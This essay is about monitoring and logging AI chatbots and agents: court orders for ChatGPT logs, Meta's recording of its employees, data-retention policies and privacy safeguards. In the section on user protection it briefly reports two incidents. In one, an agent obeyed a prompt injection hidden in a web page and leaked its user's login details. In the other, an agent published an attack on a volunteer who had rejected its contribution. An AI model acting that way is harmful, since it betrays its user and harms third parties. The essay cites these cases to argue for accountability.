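The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles to build AI systems, and other news organisations joined it (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", as quoted in OpenAI's objection to the order, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025).

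OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. The order stopped this for people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and for many businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not affect ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu customers. It also did not affect businesses with "zero data retention", because OpenAI never stores what they send or the answers they get, and so has no logs to preserve. The order therefore mainly affected individuals and smaller customers, while organisations with stricter contracts kept their protection.

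OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that Judge Ona Wang confirmed this in an order of 9 October, but that the chats already saved remained available for the case. Later in October, OpenAI said it was still storing a limited set of chats from April to September.

The publishers won access to earlier chats, which were a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). OpenAI said the Times had at first demanded 1.4 billion. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, but Wang rejected the offer, and a second judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs,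 as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The preservation order got more attention, but OpenAI's ordinary record-keeping probably exposed more. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the normal course of business. Since it usually erases deleted chats, the sample probably consisted mostly of conversations that users had left in their history. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. That is a little unfair, because many users want to go back to old chats, but a company does protect data best by not having it.

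The disclosure was also narrower than "20 million private chats" suggests. OpenAI said it would first remove names, passwords and other identifying details, and that only the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants could read the chats. They are not allowed to publish them. Removing names doesn't always hide a person, though. A colleague who read the teacher's log without her name might still recognise her from the staff meeting and the complaint.

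Removing more detail protects users better but makes the logs less useful as evidence. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They claimed it had hidden samples of chats for two years and made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*. They also accused it of destroying millions of chat histories. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* in the Daily News, which is one of the plaintiffs. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

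Courts could probably demand an agent's logs in the same way as these chatbot logs, but users would have a better objection than they had in this case. According to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, Stein noted that ChatGPT's users had submitted their messages voluntarily. An agent also collects things that nobody submitted to its deployer, such as the email from the teacher's sister.

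### Checking who is behind an agent

The agent cards that Chan and colleagues propose could name an agent's user, but somebody would first have to check that the name was real. Existing identifiers may not name the user at all; ChatGPT Agent's digital signature, for example, does not.

A bank already checks its customers' identities, so it would learn little more from an agent that identified its user, but a forum for people with a stigmatised illness might learn a lot. If the forum admitted only agents with a verified user, someone who sent an agent to read it would lose the anonymity she would have kept by visiting herself. If the forum then found it hard to tell agents from people, it might ask everyone for proof of identity. The control on agents would then have spread to people, though for now this is only a possibility.

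Financial regulation offers a model for limiting these checks. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, collects identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a threshold, so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. A similar rule for agents could exempt reading and small purchases. The deployer could also keep the user's name and give websites only a code. Chan and colleagues propose letting a third party decide whether an investigator has a good enough reason to see identifiable records, and the same third party could decide when to link a code to a name. But the deployer would still hold a list matching every code to a name, which thieves and governments would want.

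### Recording workers to train agents

Supervising an agent can involve watching the person who works with it. OpenAI's internal monitor, for example, also reads what employees type to their coding agents. In 2026, Meta went much further in watching people, using software meant to help build agents.

In April, Meta told its US staff that a programme called the Model Capability Initiative would record their keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots. The company wanted examples of people doing simple tasks that its models did poorly, such as choosing from a dropdown menu, according to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. A spokesman said that Meta would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance.

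Meta's staff could not at first opt out of having their keystrokes recorded to train AI models. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reported that they had agreed to monitoring of their work devices when they joined the company. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, partly because it could capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exemption, but Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

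Later that month an engineer found that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. Mathur (2026) reported in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that the programme was still suspended two months later, and that Meta said participation would be optional if it came back. It is unclear what Meta did with the data. A manager said in July that the latest models had not been trained on it, while Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, reportedly said the same month that it had been more useful than expected.

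The petition won half-hour pauses in the recording, and the leak seems to have ended it, at least for now. But the leak might have had less effect without the campaign. The case also partly fits Doctorow's forecast about layoffs and the monitoring of tech workers, since Meta announced the recording while it was planning to cut 10% of its workforce. As far as is known, Meta did not use the data to set targets or discipline anyone, so the recording was very different from the monitoring in an Amazon warehouse.

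The programme recorded people so that agents could copy them, so it was not strictly a control on agents. Bosworth's wider plan comes closer to one. He wanted agents to do most of the work, with staff directing and reviewing them, and to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". Under such a plan, records of human oversight also become training material, and each correction a reviewer makes could reduce the need for reviewers.

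European workers have more protection. German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime, and Italy bans electronic monitoring of productivity, according to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026). These rules are a likely reason Meta limited the programme to the United States.

An employer might also buy software to supervise agents and then use it to monitor staff. This would take little extra work, since many agents use the same email accounts, documents and customer databases as staff do. But neither OpenAI's monitor nor Meta's programme is an example of this.

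### When human work looks like a gap

Suppose an insurer has agents handle half of its claims and people handle the rest. An agent's log shows every document it opened and every rule it applied, while a human claims handler leaves a short note. When a customer complains about a refusal, the manager can reconstruct an agent's decision in minutes but has to ask a human handler what she remembers of hers. The manager might well conclude that the human handlers' work needs to be logged too.

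This resembles Volokh's equal-treatment slope, in which covering one group makes it seem unfair or odd to leave out a similar one. At present, people mostly cite the monitoring of humans as a reason to monitor agents. Chan and colleagues argue, for example, that agents which trade in financial markets may need to be monitored at least as strictly as human traders. Once agents are monitored more strictly than people, somebody could use the same argument to call for stricter monitoring of people.

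Some differences between agents and people justify logging agents in more detail. An agent may take thousands of actions in an hour and may give an unreliable account of why it took them. A human handler works more slowly, can answer questions and can lose her job for lying. The lack of a similar log for her therefore isn't necessarily a gap, but it is unknown whether employers will accept this argument. The clearest sign that logging agents had led to logging people would be an employer, insurer or regulator citing the completeness of agents' logs as its reason.

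### Promises not to keep logs

In June 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise of zero data retention. When it launched its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. The rule overrode existing agreements and allowed no opt-out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. It also applied when customers used the models through another company's cloud service.

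Anthropic's reason for requiring data logs was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. One of its managers described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Either conversation might be innocent, but together they could suggest that the user is planning an attack.

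OpenAI chose a different solution. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced in August that eligible business customers could keep zero retention, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's data stays on computers that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Software looks for patterns across conversations and reports to OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversations, even after an alert. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

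This could remove much of the conflict between monitoring and privacy, but OpenAI was still testing it with early customers. False alerts are a weakness, because OpenAI has to decide whether to act on a signal that its staff cannot check, and a customer who wants to appeal may have to hand over the conversations to prove that they were harmless. If harmful use is rare, many flagged customers will be innocent.

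Anthropic soon changed course by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy still required data to be kept for at least 30 days by default, including for the new Fable 5.2. Eligible organisations could get zero retention for internal business uses, but only until they moved to the new safeguards. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* described the change as a reversal after pressure from businesses. Its headline overstates the change, since the requirement remained the default.

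Anthropic narrowed its promise and then partly restored it for some customers, while OpenAI kept its promise for customers it approves. Individual subscribers gained nothing from either decision. Forrester notes that Anthropic's consumer plans already included a retention period, so the June rule extended to businesses a practice that already applied to individuals. The businesses objected, and within three months some of them could avoid the rule. This fits Franks's argument about what happens when surveillance reaches people with power.

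### Why a user might want a detailed log

Logs can also protect people. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an incident in which an attacker hid instructions in a web page. An agent visited the page for its user, followed the instructions, and sent the user's login details to the attacker. If the attacker then emptied the user's bank account, the bank might suspect that she had given away her password. A log that separated her instructions from the text of the web page would show that she had not.

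A detailed record of the agent's side of an exchange could also protect workers, such as a bookkeeper who approves an agent's payments. If the approval message left out the supplier's new account number, a record of exactly what she saw would show that the software had failed to warn her. A log that recorded only "approved, 14:32" would make her look careless.

Victims may need the log even more than users do. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in February 2026 an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The volunteer had never agreed to deal with the agent, and would need a record of the user's instructions to find out whether the user had asked for the attack. The publishers suing OpenAI make a similar case, since ChatGPT's logs may be the best evidence of how often it reproduced their articles.

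Logs stored by the customer protect honest users well, since they control a copy they can use to defend themselves. Victims get less protection, because a wrongdoer is free to delete the log unless an independent body can require the customer to keep it after a complaint.

### Safeguards and their costs

Monitoring without storage is the strongest protection against later misuse, because it leaves no log for a court to demand or a colleague to read. It would have protected Meta's staff from the leak. But a deployer that keeps no records can't investigate a harm that its monitor missed or show that a user was innocent.

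Deployers can store less by keeping only statistics. An official who wants to know how many agents in a town applied for loans last month needs only a count. Even a count can reveal someone if the town is small, so Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to the result. If each person can change a count by at most 1, a common method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, where the deployer chooses ε. Adding or removing one person then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. With ε = 0.5, the average error is 2 and the factor is about 1.65. An error of 2 hardly matters for a count of 400, but it makes a count of 1 useless. Because the noise is meant to hide individuals, such statistics can never show who caused a particular harm.

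Short retention limits how much a leak or a court order can expose at once. If the teacher's agent makes 40 log entries a day, a 30-day limit leaves 1,200 of them in storage, compared with about 7,300 under the six-month minimum that the AI Act will set for high-risk systems. But a firm that discovers a false invoice after two months would already have deleted the relevant entries under a 30-day limit. A deployer could compromise by keeping full logs of payments for longer and deleting summaries of private emails after a few days. Even then, a court can suspend deletion, as one did in May 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

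Access rules help when somebody has to keep the log. Chan and colleagues suggest that an investigator should get the least detail and the fewest records that the purpose requires. She might see statistics first, then records without names, and identifiable records only if she shows a compelling need. This approach slows urgent investigations, requires the deployer to pay someone to judge the requests, and depends on good security. Bosworth had assured Meta's staff that their data was "tightly controlled", but a written rule does little if the software gives everyone access. A court can also overrule the company's own limits, as one did when OpenAI offered to search the sample of chats and hand over only the relevant ones.

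The most important safeguard for workers may be a ban on using agents' logs to assess or discipline workers. A log of approvals shows how fast each reviewer works, and managers will be tempted to rank reviewers by speed. Ranking could weaken the control, because reviewers who know their employer is timing them have a reason to approve requests without reading them. Meta promised not to use its recordings for appraisals, but it could have withdrawn that promise. A contract or union agreement would be harder to change. Workers' representatives could also hold the logs, an arrangement similar to the data trusts that Chan and colleagues mention.

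Under such a ban, an employer might have proof of theft in its logs and be unable to use it. An exception for suspected serious crime, like the one German courts make for keystroke logging, would reduce this problem, provided the employer does not decide alone which suspicions are serious enough.
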